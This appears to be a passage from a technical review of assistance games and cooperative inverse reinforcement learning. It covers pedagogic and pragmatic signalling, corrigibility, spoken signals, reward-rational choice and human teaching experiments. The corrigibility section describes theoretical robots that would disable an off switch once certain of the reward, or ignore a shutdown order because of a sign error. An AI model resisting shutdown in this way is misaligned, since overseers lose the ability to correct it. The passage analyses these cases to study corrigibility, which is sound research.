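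The theorem states that in an action-separable game, in the limit where both players are perfectly reliable, the pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot form an optimal pair and each is a best response to the other. Because the sets are disjoint, the human's first action makes the robot certain of the true goal. Because that action loses no reward, the robot's best reply then gets the pair as much reward as an informed pair could get. No pair can do better than an informed pair, so these policies are optimal. Since the players share one reward, neither can gain by changing policy alone, as any gain would put the pair above the optimum.

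The proof also justifies the human's simplifying assumption that the robot will know the goal after the current step. This assumption is too optimistic in most games, but it is true here, so the action values she calculates are exact even if many steps remain. The players also don't need to search for the fixed point of Fisac and colleagues, since one round of reasoning from the literal human already reaches it.

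### Computing the signals

The algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, does the same calculation for any finite game. At the current state and belief, it:

1. works out which actions are best for a literal human under each goal;
2. computes what a literal robot would believe after each human action, and how often it would make each reply, given a finite β for the robot;
3. uses these replies to find the pedagogic human's best actions for each goal;
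4. reports failure if an action is best for two goals or falls short of the informed pair's value, and otherwise returns the list of signals for each goal.

When the robot then sees an action, it looks up the goal and does what an informed robot would do. The running time is proportional to $|\Theta| \cdot |A^H| \cdot |A^R|$. In the kitchen with six recipes and four actions per player, that product is 96, compared with the coordinator's 16,384 options at each step. This count leaves out finding the informed pair's values, which requires solving a separate planning problem for each goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe the computation required as comparable to solving the game for a robot that already knows the goal. The algorithm would also have to report failure in this kitchen, because four actions can't provide a different signal for each of the six recipes.

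### The tie returns if the robot never errs

When b is below 1/3, the separation depends on the mistakes the pedagogic human expects the literal robot to make. If that robot always chose the reply it thought best, it would build B after either move. Both moves would earn 0 points if she wanted A and 2 if she wanted B. She would have no reason to prefer either move, so a pragmatic robot could learn nothing from her choice.

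In theory, even a small chance of robot error breaks the tie, because a perfectly reliable human always chooses the action with the higher value, however small the difference. A human with finite β chooses reliably only when the difference is large enough. With b at 0.2, she needs a β of about 10 to choose correctly 99% of the time if she expects a robot with β = 1, about 67 if she expects one with β = 5, and about 1,800 for β = 10. In general, her β must grow exponentially with the robot's, so the order of the limits matters in the theorem.

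A robot that chose at random wouldn't work either. If she wanted B, each of her moves would then earn 1 point on average, so she would again be indifferent. With b at 0.2, the gap between her two moves under B is widest when the robot's β is about 1.25, close to the value of 1 that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use in their plots. The designer chooses the robot's β, so failure at one value doesn't prove that the goals are inseparable.

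These problems mostly disappear when b is at least 1/3. The literal robot then has some reason to respond to a side block by placing another side block, so the two moves have different values even if the robot never makes an error.

Although the human and robot both reason perfectly, the method has them imagine a robot that sometimes makes mistakes. The possibility of mistakes gives the human a reason to care which goal the robot thinks more likely, even when that belief would not change the robot's preferred reply. Simple elimination gives the same answer in this game. If the human wants A, the side is her only sensible move, so the top can signal B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that their hierarchy of models may not be the only way to compute the solution.

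### Too many goals for one action

One action can identify every goal only if each goal has at least one action of its own, so there can be no more goals than actions the human can distinguishably take. The Minecraft and office-supplies games both have far more goals than actions, so one action cannot always reveal the goal in either game.

People face the same shortage in fairly simple tasks. In *Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), pairs of people moved coloured blocks between rooms. One player in each pair, the principal, had a secret goal from a list of 48, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C. In one layout, the principal could start by moving a blue block to room C or by lifting a green block off a blue one. Both moves bring her one step closer to finishing. The first is consistent with 6 of the 48 goals and the second with 12, so an observer who saw the more informative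 move would still have six possible goals to choose from.

Several actions in a row could separate more goals than a single action, since four distinguishable actions give 16 possible two-step sequences. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it requires certainty after the first step. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the term *split leverage* for the case where one action is best for several goals. They leave a method that narrows the goals down over several steps to future work.

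### What the players must already agree on

The pedagogic human has to know the robot's prior belief, b, because she uses it to predict how the robot will respond to her action. In the block game, she could get b wrong and still choose the right move, because the same moves are best for every prior between 0 and 1. With more goals, the best moves may depend on the prior.

The players must also agree on which actions count as the same. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat all placements beside the stack as a single action, because the shape may face any direction. A robot that counted the four sides separately would expect a literal human who wanted A to choose each side a quarter of the time, and one who wanted B to choose each side or the top a fifth of the time. A side block would then raise its belief in A to only 5b/(4 + b), and it would build B whenever b was below 4/9. If b were 0.4 and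 the human wanted A, a robot that merged the four sides would correctly build A after a side block, but one that counted them separately would build B. A pedagogic human would make the same moves for either robot in this game, but again only because the game is so simple.

Merging actions can also remove useful signals. The human doesn't care where the shape stands, so she could reveal the goal with her first block by putting it on the left half of the table for A and the right half for B. This wouldn't lower the reward, but the opposite convention would work equally well, so the players would have to agree on one beforehand. The separation of side and top needs no such agreement, since both players can work it out from how a literal human would behave. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare this separation to a focal point.

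The two conditions are therefore sufficient for a good outcome but not necessary. The convention about the table would identify the goal in one move even though the theorem doesn't apply to it. In the office-supplies game, one round of reasoning from expert behaviour leads to the best possible pair of policies, even though signalling sacrifices some reward and many values of θ share each signal.

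### A robot that didn't need to know

The robot in the block game doesn't need to identify the goal. A pragmatic robot puts its block at the side whether the human has put hers at the side or on top. Both shapes need a block at the side, so a robot that ignored her and always put its block there would do just as well, provided she knew it would do this. She would then complete A or B with her own block.

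The example proves that a pragmatic robot can become certain where a literal robot can't. But the pragmatic robot gains nothing from this certainty, because its reply is the same under both goals. The literal robot fails because it tries to complete the more likely shape after the person has put her block at the side, and it could avoid this by leaving the choice to her. The kitchen games are a better test of goal inference because no single reply suits every recipe. If the person wants soup, the robot has to help with the soup.

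Lazarski and Fernández Fisac validated the method by computing the robot's beliefs in the block game for a range of priors and reliabilities. They didn't test it on a larger game or with participants. These calculations confirm the formulas but can't show whether people would choose the pedagogic move.

Kumar and Steyvers analysed 80 pairs who each played ten rounds of such a game. The instructions encouraged the players to share the work, but didn't ask anyone to teach. When the principal's first move was useful, it tended to rule out more of the other goals than a randomly chosen useful move would have (p = 0.002). This fits a pedagogic human, though a principal might instead move a blue block because that is the most obvious way to begin.

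The helpers were much more cautious than a pragmatic robot. They could pass instead of moving a block, and they passed on over 40% of their first turns. Kumar and Steyvers think the helpers were waiting for more evidence, but add that they may have been unsure which goals were possible. Neither reason for waiting applies in the theorem, which assumes that the robot knows every possible goal and that one action identifies the right one.

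### In what sense the robot is corrigible

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the literal robot with b below 1/3 "short-term incorrigible", because no human action can prevent it from building the wrong shape. They call the pragmatic robot "one-step corrigible", because the human can get either shape with one move, whatever the robot believed at first. The abstract of Lazarski's undergraduate thesis on the same result, *One Step to Alignment* (2026), explains "corrigible" as "responsive to correction". Corrigibility here depends on how much control the human's actions give her over the outcome.

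Researchers in AI safety usually mean something more demanding. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, published the report that introduced the term to the field. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the report, a corrigible system cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist being shut down or having its preferences changed. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, lists four requirements from that report. The system should:

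- have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button;
- have no incentive to prevent the press;
- have no incentive to press the button itself;
- have an incentive to create other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.

The block game has no shutdown button, and the robot can't resist anything the human does, so it tests none of these definitions. The closest match is the definition in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), which requires an agent to follow its overseer's instructions without influencing the overseer inappropriately. The pragmatic robot does follow what amounts to an instruction, but it has no opportunity in the game to influence the human inappropriately. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates shutdown from the other parts of corrigibility, such as not deceiving people and keeping safety measures working. The block game doesn't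 include those either.

The robot's certainty could even make it less corrigible in the stronger sense. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces a robot's willingness to be switched off to its uncertainty about what the human wants. Suppose a robot thinks that an action has a 60% chance of gaining her 10 points and a 40% chance of losing her 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average. Waiting, and letting her switch it off if the action would be bad, is worth 6 on average, so the robot prefers to wait. Once it is certain that the action would gain 10 points, waiting has no advantage. If it also thinks she would switch it off by mistake 5% of the time, waiting is worth only 9.5 points, and it would rather disable the switch.

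A pragmatic robot reaches that kind of certainty after one block. If the human put her block at the side by accident, a robot that assumed she never makes mistakes would become permanently certain of the wrong goal. In a longer game with an off switch, such a robot would assign no value to letting her use it. This risk is smaller if the robot allows for mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac present pragmatic reasoning as a remedy for the overconfidence of literal robots. That is fair when b is below 1/3 and a literal robot persists in building B, but in the limit of their theorem the pragmatic robot is more confident than the literal one.

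They also argue that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control even if it is wrong about whether she is teaching, a point that other researchers dispute. In the block game, a pragmatic robot gives more control to a human who knows how to use it. But suppose b is 0.2, this prior is accurate, and the human is literal and makes no mistakes. A literal robot always builds B, so it is right 80% of the time. A pragmatic robot is right whenever she wants A, but when she wants B, she puts her block at the side half the time and the robot completes A, so it is right only 60% of the time. The pragmatic robot responds more to her actions, including those she didn't mean as signals.

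The guarantee that she can achieve any goal covers only the goals on the robot's list. If she wanted a straight tower, she would put her block on top, and the robot would infer that she wanted B and put its own block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave out other moves, such as putting a block far away from the rest, because these are very unlikely under every goal. They expect that a robot would typically respond to such a move by losing confidence and doing nothing. Such a move might therefore be her best way to stop the robot.

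Carey shows how much damage an error in the robot's model can do, even when the human can order a shutdown. In his game, the robot can take a safe option worth 1 point or a gamble that gains 2 points or loses 50, depending on which of two equally likely goals the human has. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has flipped a sign, so that the robot expects to gain 54 points from the gamble when it would actually lose 50. A robot with this error is still uncertain about the human's goal, but it is sure of the wrong rewards, so it takes the gamble whatever the human recommends and ignores an order to shut down halfway through. The resulting 5% chance of losing 50 points outweighs everything the human could hope to gain, so no way of giving orders earns a positive reward on average.

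If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, she can ask for the safe option and then order a shutdown if the robot takes the gamble. This strategy earns 0.9 points on average. The protection fails again if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the shutdown order works. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites Carey's result as a reminder that proofs of corrigibility in these games rest on assumptions such as a correct model.

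Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds corrigibility into the robot's objective instead of deriving it from the robot's uncertainty about the goal. The objective has separate terms for deferring to the human and for keeping the off switch accessible, and both always take priority over the task reward. A robot designed this way would still have a reason to accept correction once it was certain which shape she wanted.

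## Words and other signals that earn no reward themselves

The signals in the earlier games were also moves in the task. A block at the side helps to build the shape, two staples are worth something in themselves, and even by waiting, the cook keeps it possible to make the sandwich. A spoken word can affect the reward only by changing what the robot does next, so it isn't obvious that a robot can learn from words as it learns from demonstrations.

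### A rocket with half a goal

A forum post called *Goal completion* prompted a short debate about this. In its example, a robot has to fly a passenger along an endless line of squares and stop at a space station. Each turn, it changes the rocket's velocity by a whole number from −3 to 3. Its instructions include a penalty of 1 point per turn, to make it hurry. They omit the 1,000-point penalty for a change of 3 in either direction, which kills the passenger, and the 10-point penalty for a change of 2, which is uncomfortable. The robot also watches perfect human pilots, who never change velocity by more than 1. "Goal completion" means working out the rest of the goal from these flights. The post is probably by Stuart Armstrong, since *New(ish) AI control ideas* (Armstrong, 2015) collects his own proposals under headings that include goal completion.

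Suppose the station is 7 squares away. A pilot who never exceeds a change of 1 needs six turns, while changes of +2, +1, −1 and −2 get there in four. If each uncomfortable change loses d points, the quick flight loses 4 + 2d and the gentle one loses 6, so a pilot who flies gently shows that d is at least 1. Flights over other distances can't show more than this, because a pilot can always replace a change of 2 with two changes of 1 for at most one extra turn, as the post's appendix argues. Perfect pilots therefore fly the same way for every d above 1. The robot can't distinguish a d of 10 from a d of 1.5 however many flights it watches, but the passenger could tell it the value in one sentence.

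A commenter objected that the problem hardly differed from ordinary IRL, except that the robot might use the incomplete reward function as a hint. The commenter thought it more natural to treat what the human says as evidence. The robot could learn how utterances relate to goals, or its designers could model the human as someone who models the robot and makes "goal-directed utterances". These would provide evidence about her goals "in the same way as a trajectory would".

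The author agreed that this would be the right approach given extreme computing power and properly grounded evidence about goals, but wanted to see whether weaker agents could learn anything from goal completion. The commenter replied that IRL already solves the problem in principle, and that the hint adds little information and would add none if cooperative IRL with language worked. The commenter added that anyone who expects these algorithms to fail in practice should show that a modification improves them.

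That demand seems fair, but the hint is more like the utterances than the exchange suggests, because a person also told the robot "−1 per turn". A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Goal completion* pointed out that the robot can learn nothing from this without some prior about how stated rewards relate to true ones. The true reward could include an unstated +2 per turn, which would make long flights good. The author accepted this. A very small game shows that modelling the user as someone who models the robot doesn't remove the problem.

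### Two drinks and two words

A robot is about to bring a person either tea or coffee. She is equally likely to want either, and the pair earns 1 point if the robot brings the drink she wants and 0 otherwise. Before it leaves, she says one of two invented words, "tiv" or "kov". Speaking itself doesn't earn or lose points.

A literal human has no reason to prefer one word to the other. She says each word half the time, whichever drink she wants, so the robot's belief stays at 1/2. A more reliable human wouldn't help, because neither word is a mistake.

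Another round of reasoning doesn't help either. A pedagogic human considers how a literal robot would respond to each word, but it would respond to both in the same way. She therefore has no reason to prefer one either, and a pragmatic robot learns nothing from her choice. In the block game, imagining that the robot sometimes makes mistakes broke the tie, but here the robot would make the same mistakes after either word.

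Now suppose the robot has a slight hunch that "tiv" means tea, because the words sound a little alike. It expects someone who wants tea to say "tiv" 55% of the time, and someone who wants coffee to say "kov" 55% of the time. When it hears "tiv", its belief that the human wants tea rises to 55%, so it brings tea. A human who wants tea therefore earns 1 point by saying "tiv" and 0 by saying "kov". A pedagogic human always says "tiv" when she wants tea and "kov" when she wants coffee. A pragmatic robot that hears "tiv" therefore becomes certain that she wants tea, and it would do so even if the hunch were only 50.1%.

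The hunch does have to change what the robot brings. If she wants tea only 10% of the time, a literal robot that hears "tiv" believes in tea with probability

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.55}{0.1 \times 0.55 + 0.9 \times 0.45} \approx 0.12.$$

It brings coffee whatever she says, so she is indifferent again. If the initial link between word and drink has strength q instead of 0.55, the robot is willing to bring tea only if

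$$0.1\,q \ge 0.9\,(1-q), \qquad \text{or} \qquad q \ge 0.9.$$

At exactly 0.9, the robot rates the two drinks equally. In general, if she wants tea with probability b < 1/2, the link must be at least 1 − b, so a rarer request needs a word whose meaning is already clearer.

She could avoid this by repeating the word, since extra words don't reduce her reward. If the literal robot treats each word as independent evidence, each "tiv" multiplies the odds of tea by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and eleven are just enough to raise its belief in tea above 1/2. A pedagogic human who wants tea would then say "tiv" eleven times, and one who wants coffee would say anything else. She could also break the tie by imagining a robot that makes mistakes, as in the block game, but she would then have to be very reliable to choose the right word consistently.

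### Conventions that the task can't choose between

With even odds on the two drinks, the average scores are:

| How she uses the words | Robot takes "tiv" to mean tea | Robot takes "tiv" to mean coffee | Robot ignores her |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tiv" for tea, "kov" for coffee | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Kov" for tea, "tiv" for coffee | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| At random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Either of two opposite conventions works perfectly if the person and the robot both follow it. If they follow different ones, the robot brings the wrong drink every time, which is worse than if it had ignored the person.

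In another equilibrium, which game theorists call a *babbling equilibrium*, the human speaks at random and the robot ignores her. Neither player can improve the score by changing alone, because random words carry no information about her goal and the robot would ignore informative ones.

This equilibrium is fragile when the odds are even, because the robot also loses nothing by starting to listen. It is much more stable when she wants tea only 10% of the time, because a robot that ignores her and always brings coffee is right 90% of the time, while one that acted on her random words would be right only 50% of the time. The pair would still do better with a convention, which would earn the full point every time rather than only when she wants coffee.

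The number of possible conventions grows with the number of words. With ten goals and ten words, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to give each goal its own word, and any of them works perfectly if both players use it. If each player picked one at random, they would agree on the word for one goal in ten on average, so the robot would do no better than guessing if the goals were equally likely.

### What a demonstration has that a word lacks

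The reward a demonstration earns partly determines its meaning. In the office-supplies game, the backwards convention earned less than the ordinary one because it made the human produce items she didn't want, and starting from expert behaviour led the players to the ordinary convention. In the drinks game, the two conventions earn the same reward, and ordinary behaviour favours neither. Actions can be ambiguous too, so the difference is one of degree. In the kitchen, bread suited both meals, so it could come to mean either.

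The commenter was right that a robot can apply Bayes' rule to an utterance as well as to a trajectory, but Bayes' rule needs the probability of the signal under each goal. For a literal human's trajectory, the robot can calculate this probability from the reward, but for an utterance meant to inform the robot, the reward alone isn't enough. The commenter suggested either learning the link between utterances and goals or modelling the user as someone who models the robot. In the drinks game, modelling the user this way has no effect without some link between utterances and goals, but even a weak link can become a perfect code once the players reason about each other.

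Once words have a meaning, they have three advantages over actions. The human gives up no reward by choosing the most informative word, whereas asking for 50 of each usually lost her a little on her own two items. She can also combine words to name as many goals as she likes, rather than being limited to one goal per action. And she can report preferences that her own behaviour would never reveal, such as whether the discomfort in the rocket loses 10 points or 1.5. If an emergency made each turn lose 5 points instead of 1, the robot should sometimes use changes of 2 if discomfort loses 1.5 points, but never if it loses 10.

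### Reward-rational choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a general way to interpret signals, including words. It treats each thing a person does as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody showed her the options. The designer has to specify the choice set $\mathcal{C}$, which contains everything the person could have done, and a *grounding function* ψ, which translates each option into a trajectory for the robot or a probability distribution over trajectories. The robot needs this translation because it can calculate the reward of a trajectory but not of a sentence.

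The person is then Boltzmann-rational about what her options stand for:

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

Here c is the option she chose, r is the reward function and ξ is a trajectory. The robot uses this probability to update its belief by Bayes' rule. If she never makes mistakes, the formula reduces to the constraint that her choice must be worth at least as much as every other option in the set.

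Jeon and colleagues fit many kinds of feedback into this form, sometimes after small changes to the original methods:

| What the person does | Her options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates | All trajectories | That trajectory |
| Compares two trajectories | Those two | That trajectory |
| Turns the robot off, or doesn't | Off, or nothing | The robot stops where it is, or carries on |
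| Gives an instruction | All instructions that fit the setting | A random trajectory that satisfies it |
| Writes a reward function | All functions she might have written | What the robot would do with it in training |
| Rewards or punishes | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what she expected it to do |
| Leaves a room as the robot finds it | All states of the room | A random past that leads to that state |

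A robot told "Do not go into the water" can obey the instruction literally by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

An example with invented numbers shows how the formula captures this. A robot on a river bank can stay, cross by the bridge or wade. The person wants it either to cross or to stay. If she wants it to cross, using the bridge is worth 1 point and staying is worth 0. If she wants it to stay, these values swap. Wading is worth -1 under both goals. She can say "Do not go into the water" or "Stay there". The formula treats the first instruction as an even chance of staying or using the bridge, which is worth 0.5 under both goals. The second is worth 0 if she wants the robot to cross and 1 if she wants it to stay. With β = 5, she gives the first instruction 92% of the time if she wants the robot to cross and 8% of the time if she wants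 it to stay. Hearing it therefore raises the robot's belief that it should cross from 0.5 to 0.92, although the instruction doesn't mention crossing.

The inference depends on the sentence she didn't use. If the designer had listed "Go into the water" as the only alternative, she would be equally likely to reject it under either goal, and the robot would learn nothing about whether to cross. An unobserved choice set lets the robot learn from more options than anyone could show her, but the designer may get the set wrong, a risk that Jeon and colleagues acknowledge.

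### The listener inside the formula

For an instruction, the grounding function models a listener. The speaker chooses her words as if the robot would pick at random among the trajectories that satisfy them. She is a pedagogic human addressing an imagined literal robot, and the actual robot that interprets her choice is pragmatic. Jeon and colleagues note that their formula for language is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners infer meaning beyond the literal words.

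The grounding function also contains the link between words and goals that the drinks game lacked. If "tiv" stands for tea and "kov" for coffee, the robot can use the formula to work out how much to trust each word. If both stand for a random drink, the robot learns nothing, as before. The formula doesn't supply the meanings of the words, and Jeon and colleagues describe learning which trajectories fit an instruction as a key difficulty.

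This imagined listener has no prior over goals, which matters when a word is only weakly linked to a goal. Suppose "tiv" stands for tea 55% of the time. To someone who wants tea, "tiv" then has a value of 0.55 and "kov" a value of 0.45, even if she rarely wants tea. If β is 50, she chooses the right word more than 99% of the time under the formula, and a pragmatic robot that starts with a 10% belief in tea reaches 94% after one "tiv". The literal robot in the earlier calculation ignored the same word. Each robot's inference is correct for a human who expects that kind of listener.

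A robot can draw the opposite conclusion about what a speaker wants if its designer misjudges how she expects it to interpret her words. Suppose a person says "Avoid the rug" rather than "Avoid the rug and go straight there" because she expects any sensible robot to take a direct route anyway. The designer's grounding function, however, gives direct and wandering routes equal weight when the instruction is only "Avoid the rug". Under this model, with β set to 5, someone who values a direct route at 1 point and a wandering one at 0 would choose the shorter instruction only 8% of the time, while someone who doesn't mind wandering would choose it half the time. Starting from even odds, the robot becomes 87% sure that she doesn't mind if it wanders.

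The rocket is a more serious case. In the table, a written reward function stands for the behaviour the robot would learn by optimising it in training. A robot trained on "−1 per turn" would use changes of 3 on long flights and kill the passenger. If the designer could have written a better reward function, the robot should take her choice as evidence that she doesn't much mind the passenger dying. *Goal completion* assumes a different robot, one that fills in the gaps in its instructions by watching the pilots. That robot would have no reason to draw the same conclusion from "−1 per turn".

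Demonstrations raise the same issue. The formalism lets each demonstration stand for itself, so it describes a literal human. But a person might make one of each item so that the robot will make 50 of each. To cover this case, the designer would have to ground that person's choice in the robot's response as well, which brings back the mutual dependence that Fisac and colleagues resolve with a fixed point.

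Some signals need no model of a listener, because nobody produced them to inform the robot. If a carpet is still pristine although it offers a short cut, people have presumably been walking round it, and a robot can conclude that it should too. Jeon and colleagues include such leaked information alongside deliberate communication, and combine signals by multiplying their probabilities. This is right only if the signals are independent given the reward, which is plausible for leaked information but may not hold for deliberate communication. Someone who has just told the robot to avoid the rug has less reason to demonstrate avoiding it, so the robot shouldn't interpret a later walk across the rug as if she had never spoken.

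They also have the robot choose what kind of feedback to request by calculating which kind should give it the most information about the reward. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were best at first and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. Larian and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulations.

When a person can choose which kind of feedback to give, her choice is informative too. If she turns the robot off rather than correcting it or telling it what to do, that suggests stopping it was the better remedy. Jeon and colleagues call this *meta-choice*. To learn from it, a robot would need to know which kinds of feedback she thought were available. If she didn't know the robot understood speech, her silence wouldn't show that she preferred turning it off to speaking.

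### Learning what the words mean from the results

The players could also start without a dictionary and build one from experience. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives conditions under which two learners can do this. The human's goal may change from round to round, but the convention can persist, so the assistant learns how to respond to her signals. Unlike the robot in CIRL, this assistant sees the reward after each round. If it hears "tiv", brings coffee and earns nothing, it has evidence that "tiv" does not mean coffee.

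Learning is easy if only the assistant adapts. Once the human settles on "tiv" for tea and "kov" for coffee, the assistant makes at most one mistake with each word. If both adapt, the assistant can keep misunderstanding the human. Suppose the human says "tiv" for tea, but the assistant takes it to mean coffee. After a few failures they both switch, so the human now says "kov" for tea and the assistant takes "kov" to mean coffee. The assistant still misunderstands, and they may both switch again.

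The algorithms avoid this by giving the players different roles. The human plans both halves of a joint policy, plays her own half, and rarely changes the plan. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each human action and updates only the one for the action it has just seen. It doesn't need to know the possible goals or the reward function, but it must adapt quickly when she changes her plan. The pair's total loss over T rounds, measured against 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best joint policy's reward, provably grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per round therefore tends to zero.

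Earlier research on how agents develop a language mostly studied whether learning settles into some equilibrium. Since signalling games have many equilibria, settling into one doesn't guarantee that it is a good one.

The loss falls to about $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors, if the players agree beforehand on a random string of human actions that announces a change of plan and on a code for the assistant's new policy. In a drinks game of a million rounds, the string would be 40 words long, and two more words would specify which drink to bring after "tiv" and which after "kov". The chance of the string turning up by accident is less than one in a million. During those 42 rounds, the assistant can't tell from her words what she wants to drink, but afterwards it knows her new convention exactly. It is an open question whether the players can achieve the $\sqrt{T}$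 rate without prior agreement.

These guarantees are weak for the drinks game. The best joint policy earns 1 point every round, so the theorem guarantees an average that approaches 0.63. An assistant that ignored the human would average 0.5 if the drinks were equally likely, and 0.9 if she wanted tea only 10% of the time. The algorithms may do much better than the guarantee, but in the second case the theorem doesn't show that learning the words is better than ignoring them.

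The 63% limit comes from games with too few signals. Suppose a human has three buttons and an assistant can fetch any one of a hundred ready-packed boxes. She wants a single item, and the pair earns a point if the box contains it. The best policy assigns the buttons to the three boxes that together contain the most items she might want. This is the maximum coverage problem, and with many buttons and boxes, guaranteeing more than 63% of the best possible coverage is NP-hard. The difficulty would disappear if she had a button for every item. It doesn't come from a conflict between acting well and signalling clearly, because the buttons earn no reward themselves.

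The proofs also assume that nobody chooses the human's goals in response to the pair's past play. With three drinks and two words, an opponent who could do this could limit the pair to an average of half a point per round, even though some fixed convention would have earned at least two thirds of a point. The opponent succeeds because the two players choose independently in each round and so can't switch conventions together at random.

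The theorem applies to a human who runs the prescribed algorithm. She must work out a good policy for both players, follow it even while the assistant is still making mistakes, and change it only when the algorithm requires it. With a real user, the assistant can control only its own part of the algorithm.

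## People teaching with coloured tiles

Designers cannot make users follow a prescribed algorithm, so they have to observe how people signal their goals. Psychologists have studied whether people change their behaviour when someone is learning from it, and how much the learner gains. Their data also led to a dispute about whether a robot should assume that people are teaching.

### Do the task, or show it

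The main experiments are in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). In the first, 60 online workers moved a marker around a grid with three possible destinations. The experimenters told half of them where the reward was and paid them for reaching it. They told the other half to show a partner where it was, and promised them a bonus based on how well the partner did.

One destination was in the lower right corner and another was further up on the same side. Someone heading for the upper one could go right and then up, or up and then right. Both routes are equally short, but the second is clearer because most of the first would also suit someone heading for the corner. For two of the destinations, people who were showing took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task. Those who were showing chose it more often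 even though anyone watching would see where they ended up.

The second experiment used a goal that a single walk doesn't reveal. A grid contained white tiles, a yellow tile worth 10 points, and orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each of these three colours was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Participants earned 2 cents per point. All participants first practised working out which colours were safe, then played one round with each of the eight reward functions. Before each round, the experimenters told them which colours were safe. They also told the "Show" group, but not the "Do" group, that another person would watch their walk and then apply what they learned to a different grid. That person's points would be added to the participant's own bonus.

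A person who only wants the 10 points takes a short route that avoids dangerous tiles. If orange and purple are both safe, this route may cross only one of them, or neither, and the observer learns little about the rest. Ho and colleagues analysed 58 participants and found three differences:

| Measure | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of steps on coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
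| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People who were showing visited several safe colours, stayed on them even when white tiles were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. They earned as many points as the others (p = 0.80). This would be expected if they looped only over safe tiles, because the game had no penalty for extra steps.

### A bonus for changing the learner's belief

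In the 2016 model, the teacher picks a whole path according to how strongly it would make a literal observer believe in the true reward. The reward she collects on the way affects her choice only through what the observer infers. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced this with a teacher who also cares about her own points. At each step, she acts as if her reward were

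$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \kappa\,\big(b'(\theta) - b(\theta)\big),$$

where θ is the true goal, and b and b′ are a literal observer's belief in it before and after the step. The number κ is how much she cares about teaching. If κ is 0, she is a literal human. Ignoring discounting, the bonuses over a whole walk add up to κ times the total rise in the observer's belief.

An example shows why such a teacher would loop. Suppose that orange is safe, and that an orange tile and a white tile are equally good next steps towards the goal. The observer initially thinks orange is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and expects a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1. This walker would step on orange half the time if orange were safe and 12% of the time if it were dangerous, so one step on orange raises the observer's belief that it is safe from 0.5 to 0.81. If the teacher faces the same choice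 twice more and picks orange each time, the belief rises to 0.95 and then 0.99. With κ = 10, the three steps earn her bonuses of 3.1, 1.4 and 0.4 points. She loses no points by lingering, but if she discounts the future at all, she will eventually prefer to collect her 10 points. A loop between two safe colours is especially useful because every step lands on a tile the observer is unsure about.

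Ho and colleagues checked whether this model explained the recorded walks better than one in which the observer learns almost nothing from the walker's steps, so there is no point in teaching. It was significantly better for seven of the eight reward functions in the Show group, but for only one in the Do group.

### What the learners gained

Standard IRL algorithms benefit from showing even without a model of teaching. In the 2016 study, Ho and colleagues ran maximum-likelihood IRL, which searches for the reward weights that make the observed behaviour most probable, on the walks from both groups. Its estimates were closer to the true weights for the Show group's walks than for the Do group's.

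In 2018, they tested human learners on the same 464 recorded walks. Each learner watched one walk and judged whether each of the three colours was safe. The experimenters told half the learners that the walker knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. They assigned this instruction independently of what the walker was really doing, so some learners wrongly believed that a "Do" walk was a lesson.

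Walks from the Show group raised the odds of a correct judgment by a factor of 1.5, and telling learners that the walk was a lesson raised them by a factor of 1.14. Ho and colleagues describe these as increases in accuracy, but they are odds ratios, so the gains in accuracy are smaller. If a learner was right 80% of the time without either advantage, a walk from the Show group would raise that to 86%, and telling the learner it was a lesson would raise it to 82%.

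On a scale from 0 to 100, learners were 3.3 points more confident after a Show walk and 3.6 points more confident if they believed the walk they saw was a lesson. The instruction therefore raised confidence about as much as better evidence did, although it improved accuracy much less.

In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) reanalysed these data and added a new task with green "jumper" tiles, which were either strong or weak. Strong jumpers carried the walker two squares three quarters of the time and one square otherwise, and weak jumpers had these probabilities reversed. Landing on a red tile lost 10 points, so trying to jump over one lost 2.5 points on average if the jumpers were strong and 7.5 if they were weak. Someone who attempts such a jump shows that she expects it to work, even if it fails. The 41 people who were showing made more jumps than the 39 who weren't,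 and a larger share of their jumps were risky.

Learners who watched the Show group had more than twice the odds of correctly judging how strong the jumpers were. Telling them that the walk was a lesson made no significant difference (p = 0.90). Ho and colleagues suggest that interpretation may have had little effect in this task because it had only two possible answers.

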